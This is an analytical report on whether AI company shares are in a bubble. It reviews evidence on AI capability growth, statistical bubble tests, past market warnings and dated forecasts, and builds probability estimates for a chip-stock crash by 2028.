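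Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the first ratio, an extrapolated horizon of ten hours would shrink to about 18 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark and company figures don't measure the same thing, but what customers pay for is closer to what the company figures measure.

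### The jump in pretraining

The other main evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gives the correct piece a probability of p, its loss is −ln(p), so better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Using these data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

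The record covers 13 models from one company, tested on that company's own code. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that explains the jump, part of it is catching up and won't continue at the same speed.

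Two broader capability indexes, the ECI and the MCI, show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use multiple tokens, the small pieces of text they produce one after another. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

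A smaller acceleration has better support. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

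AI was improving faster than before while AI companies' shares fell. This can happen because a share price already includes the progress investors expect, and because progress can hurt some shareholders, such as those who own shares in companies with older chips.

### What people do with it

Use of AI is growing quickly, though more slowly than its capability. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. ChatGPT had a little over 800 million a year earlier, according to Tech.eu, so the number rose by up to half.

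Programming is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, because AI is good at it and programmers were early adopters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the firm didn't have to undo a larger share of them.

AI can increase coding without increasing software output as much. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

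A gap like this can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a job that took 100 hours takes 77, and the same team can release 30% more. Even if the writing took no time, the team could release only 56% more. Better models would then add little until companies reorganized the other 64 hours of work, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before they gained much from electric motors. AI may well speed up that work too, so the gain could exceed 30%.

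So far, AI's clearest effect on the economy as a whole comes from building it rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that data-center construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because much of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the total is about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

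These figures can't justify share prices, because the first 0.3% lasts only while companies keep building and the rest depends on share prices staying high. Investors are paying for productivity gains that mostly haven't arrived, which is normal for a new technology and was true of British railways in 1836.

### A statistical test for explosive prices

Because nobody can observe fundamental value, some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of prices alone. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the standard test, known as PSY, in 2015. Central banks use it to monitor markets, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*. It works like this:

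1. Take the logarithm of a share price or index over some period, such as five years of monthly figures.
2. Estimate how each month's change depends on the level the month before: change = α + β × previous level + noise. (The full version also includes a few earlier changes.)
3. If β is zero, the price is a random walk, and its level is no guide to its next move. If β is positive, the price is "explosive", because it tends to rise faster the higher it gets.
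4. Divide β by its margin of error to get a test statistic.
5. Repeat this for every possible starting month and keep the largest statistic. Then move the end of the period forward a month and start again.
6. Simulate a large number of random walks to find out how big the statistic gets by luck. Only 5% of random walks exceed the 5% threshold.
7. Date the start of a bubble to the month when the statistic rises above its threshold, and the end to the month when it falls back.

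A share that gains 2% every month isn't explosive by this definition, but one that gains 1%, then 2%, then 3% is. The test therefore detects acceleration, which was also one of Greenwood and colleagues' better warning signs. To call the acceleration a bubble, one must also assume that fundamental value doesn't accelerate by itself.

### How a real technology sets off the alarm

Chen and colleagues show that this assumption fails when a major new technology arrives. For example, a company's existing business might pay $10 million a year forever, and everyone might know that a new technology will add another $10 million a year, starting in 11 years. At a 10% discount rate, the existing business is always worth $100 million. The new business will be worth another $100 million in year 10, and less before then.

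| Year | Value of the new business | Value of the company | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $38.6m | $138.6m | – |
| 1 | $42.4m | $142.4m | 2.8% |
| 5 | $62.1m | $162.1m | 3.6% |
| 10 | $100m | $200m | 4.8% |
| 11 | $100m | $200m | 0% |

The price accelerates for ten years and then stops rising, although no investor has made a mistake or hoped to sell to a greater fool. The new business gains 10% a year only because its profits are getting closer. Investors who demand 10% a year would hold a pure bubble only if they expected it to grow at that rate too, so the two look the same until year 10.

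Chen and colleagues simulated markets with no bubbles but with a technology whose contribution to dividend growth rises and then fades. At the 5% threshold, the bubble test should give a false alarm in 5% of simulations. It gave one in 93% when applied to prices with the long-run trend removed, and in 100% when applied to prices relative to dividends.

When false alarms are that common, an alarm is very weak evidence of a bubble. Suppose the chance of a bubble is 50% and the test catches 95% of real bubbles. An alarm then raises that chance to 95% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only to 50.5% if the rate is 93%.

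The false-alarm rate depends a lot on the technology simulated. In one variant, letting investors learn about the technology over time raised the rate from 10.4% to 29.0%. That is still far too high, but an alarm would then provide some useful information.

### The Nasdaq after allowing for technology

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues subtract the effect of technology from prices before running the test. They measure technology by total factor productivity (the output that the amounts of labor and capital don't account for), investment in information technology, and patents. They estimate how the Nasdaq Composite moved with these measures in years when they assume there was no bubble (1975–1990 for the dot-com boom and 2006–2019 for AI). They then use that relationship to predict later prices, and run the test on the gap between the actual and predicted index.

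| Data | Test statistic | 10% threshold | 5% threshold | Explosive periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–2005, unadjusted | 2.20 | 1.92 | 2.18 | May 1996; November 1999 to March 2000 |
| 1975–2005, adjusted | 1.95 | 1.92 | 2.18 | December 1999 to March 2000 |
| 1975–2025, unadjusted | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.24 | November 1999 to March 2000 |
| 2006–2025, adjusted | −0.28 | 1.81 | 2.05 | None |

On this account, technology explains the Nasdaq's rise until about 1997, and only the last four months before the peak were explosive. That would make both sides of the dot-com argument partly right, but the evidence is thin. The adjusted statistic barely passes the 10% significance threshold and misses the 5% one. It passes neither if the no-bubble years end in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990.

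The adjusted test found no AI bubble. From 2020 to 2025 the Nasdaq averaged 17% below the predicted level, and it peaked at 4% above that level in July 2023. The result held for all 121 choices of no-bubble years that the researchers tried. The paper describes the AI result as uniform, but one version of the test with six extra economic and financial measures passed the 10% threshold.

Even the unadjusted test found no explosive period in the index after March 2000, so the adjustment doesn't explain the negative result for the AI rally. Chen and colleagues present AI as a case where the standard test finds explosive behavior and theirs doesn't, but the standard test's finding came from the dot-com months in the same data. However, they cite a 2025 study by Basele, Phillips and Shi that used the standard test and found explosive behavior in the Nasdaq during the AI rally, so the result seems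 to depend on which years are tested.

### What the adjustment can hide

The predicted price is only as reliable as the estimated relationship between IT investment and the Nasdaq, which changed a great deal. Holding the other measures constant, a 10% rise in IT investment went with a Nasdaq about 4% higher in 1975–1990 and about 23% higher in 2006–2019. If IT investment grows by half, the earlier relationship predicts a 20% rise in the index and the later one a 138% rise. The coefficients also failed Chen and colleagues' formal test of stability in both periods.

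There may be no stable long-run relationship. Two series that both rose through the 2010s can look closely related without being so. Chen and colleagues test for a relationship and get a statistic of −2.67, which passes their threshold of −2.58, but that threshold is meant for a series that researchers observe directly. For what is left over after fitting three measures to the data, the usual 5% threshold is around −4.1, and the statistic falls well short of it.

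A more basic problem is that a boom can raise investment and patents. If high share prices help to pay for data centers, the method counts those data centers as a reason for the high share prices. Using the 2006–2019 relationship, it would completely miss a bubble that lifted the Nasdaq by 10% if the bubble also led companies to raise IT investment by about 4.5%. Such an increase is plausible when Anthropic alone can raise $81 billion in a single share sale.

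Chen and colleagues found no sign that share returns predict later changes in their technology measures, but they say this doesn't rule out feedback from share prices to technology. They argue that because such feedback normally makes a bubble harder to find, explosive prices after the adjustment are good evidence of one, but finding none doesn't rule one out. On that reading, the paper's reassuring result about AI is its weaker one. As in Nicholas's study of the 1920s, patents also can't show that shareholders would profit.

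### Bubble behavior in single companies

Abir Sarkar and Martin Wells, statisticians at Cornell University, worry about another kind of false alarm, caused by changes in volatility. The usual thresholds come from simulated prices with constant volatility. Real shares have calm and volatile periods, and a few large gains in a volatile period can look like acceleration.

Their test starts from a fixed date and adds one day at a time. At each step they estimate δ, the factor by which one day's price carries over to the next. For a random walk, δ is 1. The test statistic is n × (δ − 1), where n is the number of days, and it has to exceed ln(n) ÷ 10 for at least two months to indicate a bubble. After 1,000 trading days, this requires δ to be above about 1.0007. They set the threshold for the end of a bubble separately, using simulated bubbles instead of random walks.

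Sarkar and Wells applied this to 12 large technology and chip companies, with data that ended in the first months of 2026.

| Company | Period of bubble behavior |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still going when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still going |
| Micron | From October 2025, still going |

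The paper's text gives these dates for Nvidia, but two of its charts show January to August 2024. Meta, Palantir, Broadcom and the chip-equipment maker ASML had shorter episodes. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had none that lasted.

In a simpler test on the whole of 2022–2026, six of the 12 companies passed the threshold. Random walks pass it about 10% of the time, so about one of the 12 would pass by luck alone. Sarkar and Wells compare their test with an older one that flagged 11 of the 12, which they consider implausible. This is a weak argument against the older test, because they chose these companies for their exposure to the same boom. Their test's better performance on simulated data is a stronger argument for it. In one setup, it found the start of 82% of the bubbles, while the older test found 76%.

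For most of the companies, the 95% confidence interval for δ includes 1, so an ordinary random walk remains possible. Only Micron's interval lies entirely above 1. But Micron's memory chips are scarce, so its share price may have accelerated because its expected profits did.

An alarm from this test also isn't a signal to sell. Nvidia's episode ended in September 2024, and two months later its shares reached $147. When Sarkar and Wells ran the test on the 1990s Nasdaq, it dated the start of the bubble to April 1995. An investor who sold that August would have sold with the index at about 1,005, which is lower than the 1,114 it fell to at the bottom of the crash in October 2002.

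### Where the two studies disagree

Neither paper found explosive behavior in the Nasdaq during the AI rally, though their conclusions seem opposed. The prices of a few shares can accelerate while an index of thousands doesn't, so a proper comparison needs the results for individual companies. Chen and colleagues also tested seven large companies, this time adjusting for each one's revenue and research spending per share.

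| Company | PSY, unadjusted | PSY, adjusted | Sarkar and Wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Explosive | No | From October 2025 |
| Nvidia | Explosive | No | 2023–24 |
| Microsoft | Explosive | No | No |
| Tesla | Explosive | Explosive | 2020–21 |
| Apple | No | Explosive | No |
| Meta | No | No | Briefly |
| Amazon | No | No | No |

Both papers identify Tesla as a bubble. Their results for Alphabet and Nvidia differ only after Chen and colleagues make their adjustment. Sarkar and Wells's test distinguishes accelerating prices from volatile ones, but it doesn't distinguish a bubble from rising profits, so a successful technology could also trigger it. Their claim that Alphabet is in a bubble is most safely read as meaning that its price was accelerating.

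The adjustment for Nvidia has the opposite weakness. Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from other companies' spending on AI, so the test shows that its share price kept up with that spending. It can't show whether the spending will pay off, which investors were worrying about in the fall of 2026. Revenue would similarly have justified the share prices of many telecom equipment makers in early 2000.

Neither paper estimates how overpriced any share was, and both samples end before the fall in AI shares. New data might not help much. Prices have dropped while companies have kept building, so Chen and colleagues' method would probably now find AI shares even cheaper relative to the technology. British railway investment more than tripled between 1845 and 1847 while railway shares were falling. By that measure, the shares would have looked cheaper every year, yet they kept falling until about 1850.

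## Which forecasts about AI companies the record supports

Past warnings about technology shares have often correctly predicted a crash but not its date. The best-known ones came in December 1996, more than three years before the internet bubble burst.

### The warnings of 1996

On December 3, 1996, the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller told the Federal Reserve's governors that American shares were far too expensive. Two days later the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, made the phrase "irrational exuberance" famous in his speech *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (Greenspan, 1996). He only asked how anyone would know when such exuberance had pushed prices too high, and gave no threshold or date.

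Between Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech in December 1996 and the market peak in March 2000, American shares returned another 114%, including dividends, according to *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* (Elfenbein, 2014). R Street's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now* shows that the Nasdaq tripled after inflation by the end of 1999 and was back at its December 1996 level in September 2001, so someone who sold Nasdaq shares on the day of the speech had to wait almost five years to buy them back at the same real price. A broad range of American shares held from the speech until December 2014 returned about 8% a year.

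In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, Campbell and Shiller divided share prices by average earnings over the previous ten years. In American data going back to 1872, this ratio explained 30% of the variation in price growth over the following ten years. Valuations are much less useful for forecasting over short periods. The ratio of dividends to prices, for example, explained less than 1% of the variation in price changes over the next year.

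According to CFO, a finance magazine, their 1996 warning was about the next ten years. It was wrong, as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was about 90% higher in December 2006. They repeated the warning in early 2001, using prices from the start of 2000, when their ratio stood at 44.9, far above the previous record of 28.0 in 1929. One of their calculations, based on dividends, implied that shares would lose 45% of their real value in ten years. (The paper says 55%, but a fall of 0.6 in the natural logarithm leaves 55% of the value.) The actual loss was about 40%, so the approach that had failed in 1996 produced a very good forecast a few years later.

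### Dated predictions about AI shares

Capital Economics, a research firm in London, has published a series of predictions about AI shares with specific dates. In 2024 it expected the S&P 500 to reach 6,500 in 2025 and the AI bubble to burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business' *AI-driven stock bubble to burst in 2026, report finds*. Its chief markets economist, John Higgins, said the exact timing was "impossible" to predict, The Wealth Advisor reported.

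The index did pass 6,500 in 2025, but by then the firm had dropped its forecast of a 2026 crash and expected the index to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (interactive investor, *Five macro themes tipped to shape markets in 2026*). In February 2026 Higgins forecast that the bubble would burst in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027*). Five weeks later he concluded that the AI stock bubble had already burst and that a different one was growing (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). In September the firm forecast that the index would end 2026 at 8,250 and 2027 at 6,500 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*).

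The firm therefore expects prices to fall to the level where it once expected them to peak. If that forecast is exactly right, someone who sold at 6,500 in 2025 to avoid the crash could buy back at the same price two years later.

Whether the original prediction, which the firm gave up, came true depends on what "burst" means, and the firm never gave a threshold. AI shares fell steeply in the fall of 2026, and Nvidia lost almost half its value, but the S&P 500 was still around 6,900 on November 20. The firm was right about the rise, and it points out on the page for its podcast, *The Weekly Briefing*, that it had been more optimistic about AI shares than most.

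The investment firm Evercore ISI made a more complete forecast in October 2025. It expected the S&P 500 to end 2026 at 7,750 and gave a 30% chance that it would reach 9,000, according to Axios' *S&P could hit 9,000 by end of 2026* (2025). Both outcomes now look very unlikely.

Forecasts for 2027 vary widely. The most pessimistic in the table below comes from Joachim Klement of the British investment bank Panmure Liberum, who expects the AI bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028. In mid-September he expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,300 by the end of 2027, but about three weeks later he cut that forecast to 5,000 (卞, 2026, *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？*). The Barclays figure comes from MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026), and the highest forecast comes from Ma's *Stock market correction?* (2026).

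| Forecaster | S&P 500 in 2027 | Change from November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Klement | 5,000 | −28% |
| Capital Economics | 6,500 | −6% |
| Barclays | 8,700 | +26% |
| The most optimistic investment chief | 10,000 | +45% |

None of these would be a crash by the 40% standard, although AI shares would probably move more than the index. Klement advises clients to wait to sell until the index falls below its average over the past 200 trading days.

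### Sornette's end dates

Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, has tried to predict when bubbles will end from prices alone. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, give the group's formula as:

ln P = A + B(T − t)ᵐ + C(T − t)ᵐ × cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)

P is the price on day t, and T is the day the bubble ends. The B term makes the price rise faster as T approaches. If m is 0.5, for example, a price might be at 37% of its final level 400 days before the end and at 61% with 100 days to go, so it gains 65% in the first 300 days and another 65% in the last 100. Sornette attributes this acceleration to investors copying one another.

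The C term adds waves of optimism and doubt, each shorter than the last by a constant ratio. If one wave lasts eight months and each later wave lasts half as long as the one before, they must all finish within 16 months, which gives the bubble's end date. In this theory, a bubble can end in a crash or just stop growing.

Fitting the formula means choosing seven numbers, which makes it flexible enough to fit waves to almost any data. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026), a study of networks rather than markets, reports that a simple version of the test found at least three waves in 60% of series of pure noise. Adding stricter checks eliminated these false alarms.

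In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues describe a bet one of them made on the method. The method predicted that Japanese government bonds would crash at the end of May 1995, so he bought $1 million of options that would pay off if the bonds fell. The crash didn't come, and only careful trading prevented a loss.

They also looked at the S&P 500's main low points from 1994 to 1997. The gaps between the first four were 403, 182 and 97 days, each about half the one before, so the next gap should have been about 48 days. It was 44, ending in the market fall of October 1997. But the pattern also required another low about 20 days later, which didn't occur.

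Tests on past data are weak evidence, because researchers can keep adjusting a method until it works. Cao and colleagues report that their version earned 34% a year on share prices from 2018 to 2024, but those prices were already known. Sornette's group dealt with this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of each forecast document about six months before releasing the document itself. The fingerprint was a string of characters that would change if anyone edited the file, so the group couldn't rewrite a forecast or hide a failure.

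*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) began with forecasts for four assets. Brazilian shares and gold changed course within the predicted dates. A bond index had changed course just before the group published its forecast, and the result for cotton was unclear. In May 2010 the group named seven more bubbles and gave end dates for four of them, including the Nasdaq (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010).

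In the largest test, that November, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) forecast when bubbles in 25 assets would end. The researchers later gave about 15 of these forecasts their top score and three their lowest, but they were judging their own work, by a standard they called "somewhat subjective". At least 20 of the 25 assets also fell sharply within three days of the last prices in the analysis, so most of the successes came from a single dip in world markets. The Nasdaq-100 forecast got the top score even though the index was higher when the group unsealed the forecasts in May 2011 than when it had sealed them.

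Outside tests have been less favorable. *On the nature of the stock market* reports that fitting the formula to prices every day produced too many false alarms and only a limited advantage. Sornette and a colleague defended the method in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* with 20 major cases and tests on 20 years of Hong Kong data, but called the problem "still in its infancy".

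None of the sealed tests covered a boom as large as the one in AI. Sornette and colleagues explained that major bubbles end only once or twice a decade, so testing the method on them would take longer than an academic career.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, which a meteorologist devised in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a simple way to compare forecasters:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

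The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Nasdaq crashed in 2000, four years after the warnings of 1996. The table shows the scores of four people, each of whom kept the same estimate of the

 chance of a crash for every year from 1997 to 2000.

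| Forecast every year | Score in each of the first three years | Score in year four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The person who said 90% every year was eventually right but has by far the worst score, worse than the person who never expected a crash. Someone with a talent for timing, who said 10% for three years and then 70%, would score 0.03.

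Forecasters also get the best (lowest) expected score by giving the probability they believe. If you think the chance of a crash is 30% and say so, your expected score is 0.21. If you say 90% instead, it is 0.57.

Most predictions about AI shares can't be scored like this because they don't include a probability. Suppose we treat Capital Economics' original forecast as a 90% chance of a burst in 2026. If a burst means a 40% fall in the S&P 500, the forecast will score 0.81 unless the index falls that far before the end of December. If a steep fall in the leading AI shares is enough, it scores 0.01.

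### Building one forecast

The PHLX index of American-listed chip shares suits an AI forecast because chip makers receive much of the money that companies spend on data centers, and because the index limits each company's weight. A testable question is whether, by December 4, 2028, the index will fall at least 40% from any closing level it reaches on or after December 4, 2026.

American chip makers met Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a run-up by November 2024 at the latest. Nvidia's share price rose 717% between January 2023 and November 2024, according to Sarkar and Wells. Nvidia made up about a quarter of the value of American chip makers at the start of that period. Even if the other companies' share prices had not changed, the industry would have gained about 180%, while the American market rose by roughly half.

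The two years in which that run-up could have ended in a crash are now over. The PHLX index lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026 ("Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...", 24/7 Wall St., December 2026), which is a steep fall but not a crash. In an index weighted purely by size, Nvidia would count for much more, and the fall may have come close to 40%. Judged by the PHLX index, someone who applied the historical crash rate of 53% in November 2024 would score 0.28, while someone who used the ordinary rate of 14% would score 0.02.

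It's less clear whether chip shares are in a new run-up. At one point in November 2026, Nvidia's share price was lower than it had been two years earlier. But Deutsche Bank found that leading AI shares had doubled in two years and beaten the rest of the market by at least 50%. That puts them somewhere between Greenwood and colleagues' 50% and 100% thresholds, where the crash rates were 20% and 53%. The 36% crash rate at the 75% threshold is a reasonable starting estimate.

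Three things might change that rate:

- **New shares.** Companies that had recently issued many new shares were about 1.5 times as common in the run-ups that crashed as in the others. Anthropic has just made a record share sale, and James Reilly of Capital Economics expects many more. But the two groups overlap a lot, so the middle estimate uses 1.2.
- **Debt.** In the past cases, debt mostly affected how much damage a crash did. But Reilly notes that the largest cloud companies will probably spend more cash than they bring in during 2027, so chip orders will depend more on lenders.
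- **Revenue.** Vicky Redwood, also of Capital Economics, calculates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers must grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. She expects that spending to fall by about 10% in 2028, as Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports. On the other hand, the data centers now in use are covering their costs, and Nvidia's shares are cheap relative to its profits. The middle estimate assumes that these cancel out.

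The adjustments are easiest to make with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 20% | 36% | 53% |
| Odds | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| New shares | × 1.0 | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| Debt | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| Revenue | × 0.8 | × 1.0 | × 1.2 |
| Adjusted odds | 0.20 | 0.74 | 2.64 |
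| Chance of a crash | 17% | 43% | 73% |

**The result is about a 40% chance of a crash within two years, but anything from 17% to 73% is defensible.** The multipliers are judgments, and another careful person would choose different ones. The choice of comparison set matters more, as shown in the next table, which applies the middle adjustments to different starting rates.

| Comparison set | Historical rate | After adjustment |
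|---|---|---|
| National stock markets that doubled | 10% | 13% |
| American industries in any two years | 14% | 18% |
| American industries that rose 50% | 20% | 25% |
| American industries that rose 75% | 36% | 43% |
| American industries that rose 100% | 53% | 60% |
| Technologies with a build-out boom | 75% | 80% |

The first and last rows define a bad ending differently, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

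If share prices moved at random, with no bubble and no upward trend, an index with yearly volatility of 25% would have about a 30% chance of falling 40% from some high point within two years. At a volatility of 35%, which is plausible for chip shares, the chance would be about 60%. So 40% isn't a bold forecast for this index, and a crash wouldn't prove there had been a bubble.

### Six forecasts to check

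Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* against asking whether "AI" as a whole is a bubble, because chip makers, data-center owners, model developers and start-ups face different risks. The forecasts below follow that advice. The first probability comes from the calculation above, and the others are rougher judgments.

| Forecast | Chance | Support from past cases | What would refute it |
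|---|---|---|---|
| The PHLX chip index falls at least 40% from a closing level on or after December 4, 2026, by December 4, 2028 | 40% | Moderate | No such fall |
| By the end of 2031, most AI start-ups that raised venture capital in 2025 have closed or sold for less than they raised | 75% | Strong | Half or more are still independent or sold for at least what they raised |
| From December 2026 to December 2031, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN return less on average than an equally weighted S&P 500 | 60% | Moderate | They return as much or more |
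| By the end of 2028, a borrower that owes at least $1 billion for AI chips or data centers defaults | 70% | Strong | No such default |
| AI revenue from outside customers in 2030 is less than ten times its 2026 level | 75% | Moderate | It grows at least tenfold |
| METR's time horizon for the best public model is at least four times as long in November 2028 as in November 2026 | 90% | Weak | It is less than four times as long |

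Start-up failures are the easiest to predict. For example, most British bicycle companies of the 1890s failed. But most start-ups fail in ordinary times too, so this forecast could come true without a bubble.

In the third forecast, the S&P 500 companies represent the businesses that use AI. Customers of the telecom networks did much better than the people who paid for the fiber, and competition between data centers could likewise favor AI's users over the people who pay for the data centers. The forecast has only a 60% chance of being right because CoreWeave and Nebius had already lost at least half their value by early November. People who bought into telecom after its crash, as Warren Buffett's group did, paid far less than the original investors. Infrastructure owners also sometimes do well, as they did with the railways of the 1830s.

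A large default on AI debt is likely. Both the railway boom of the 1860s and the telecom boom produced several large defaults, and many of those in telecom came well after share prices had peaked. The cases don't support forecasting a repeat of 1873, when borrowers defaulted on more than a third of American corporate bonds. Much of today's AI debt is owed by companies like Amazon, which have other profitable businesses.

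AI revenue would have to grow about 78% a year to rise tenfold between 2026 and 2030. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that, and OpenAI's has stalled. Britain's railways earned a quarter of what investors had implicitly expected in 1845, although the lines of the 1830s met their forecasts.

The last forecast relies more on current data than on history. Railways and the internet kept growing after their share prices collapsed, but that was mostly growth in use. Independent inventors filed far fewer patents in the 1930s. A crash could also interrupt the expensive training that AI progress depends on. But the time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so they could quadruple in two years even if progress slowed considerably. METR may run out of tasks hard enough to measure them before then.

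One miss wouldn't discredit the list. If all six probabilities are right, the expected Brier score is about 0.19. A score well above 0.25 would mean that giving every forecast a 50% probability would have scored better, though six forecasts about the same industry are too few to prove much.

### What the prediction markets said

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 22 cents implies about a 22% chance. One of its contracts asks whether the AI bubble will burst in 2026. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* gives the rules, which require at least three events from a list within 90 days. The list includes:

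- Nvidia's share price closing 50% below its record
- a fund that tracks American-listed chip shares closing 40% below its record
- OpenAI or Anthropic declaring bankruptcy
- another company buying OpenAI
- the rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, falling to $1 for five days in a row.

In early June 2026, the market price implied a 21.2% chance that the AI bubble would burst that year, according to ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*. Orrery's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, from later that summer, gives 22%. Both prices predate the fall in AI shares, so they are out of date.

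They were probably too high even then. A 40% chance of a crash over two years is about 14% over seven months, if the risk is constant. A crash would amount to roughly one event on the list, and the contract requires three. Nvidia came close to the first event in November, but the chip index was still far from a 40% fall.

Trading was also thin. It totaled about $2.3 million by early June, according to ClearMarket, but only about $1,500 in the previous day. The price Orrery recorded had moved more than five percentage points in a day, apparently on about $2,500 of trading, so one person with a few thousand dollars might have been able to move it that far.

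Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist who is usually optimistic, gave a similar probability for a vaguer event. In September he raised his odds of a bad outcome for shares over the rest of the decade from 20% to 30%.

### If AI can do the research

The strongest objection to all of these forecasts is that AI may have no precedent. Unlike railways, AI already does a growing part of the work of improving the technology. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before is early evidence of this. If AI could automate most research, including in medicine, energy and manufacturing, revenue might grow faster than in any earlier boom. Past booms would then be the wrong cases to forecast from. Wang and Chen, who don't go that far, call the comparison with earlier booms "useful but dangerous".

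Every new technology lacks an exact precedent, and investors have often used this to justify high prices. But their past use of this argument doesn't show that it is wrong for AI. Automating research would be a much bigger change than a faster way to travel or send data.

The effect of fast AI progress on share prices is harder to predict. Fiber owners went bankrupt partly because their technology improved so fast. If AI designs much better chips, today's chips will lose value sooner, and the companies that borrowed to buy them will have trouble repaying their debts. If AI finds ways to train good models cheaply, new competitors could push down the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. A few companies might instead keep their lead and earn more than any company in history. Fast progress makes both heavy losses and record profits more likely, which is a reason to widen the range of the forecast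 but not necessarily to raise or lower it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI automates most research by the end of 2028. If the chance of a crash is somewhere between 10% and 70% in that case and 40% otherwise, the overall chance of a crash is between 31% and 49%. The historical rates are of little use to someone who is nearly certain that AI will automate most research by then.

Revenue should show fairly early whether the objection is right. AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to more than triple between 2026 and 2028 to be on course for a tenfold rise by 2030.
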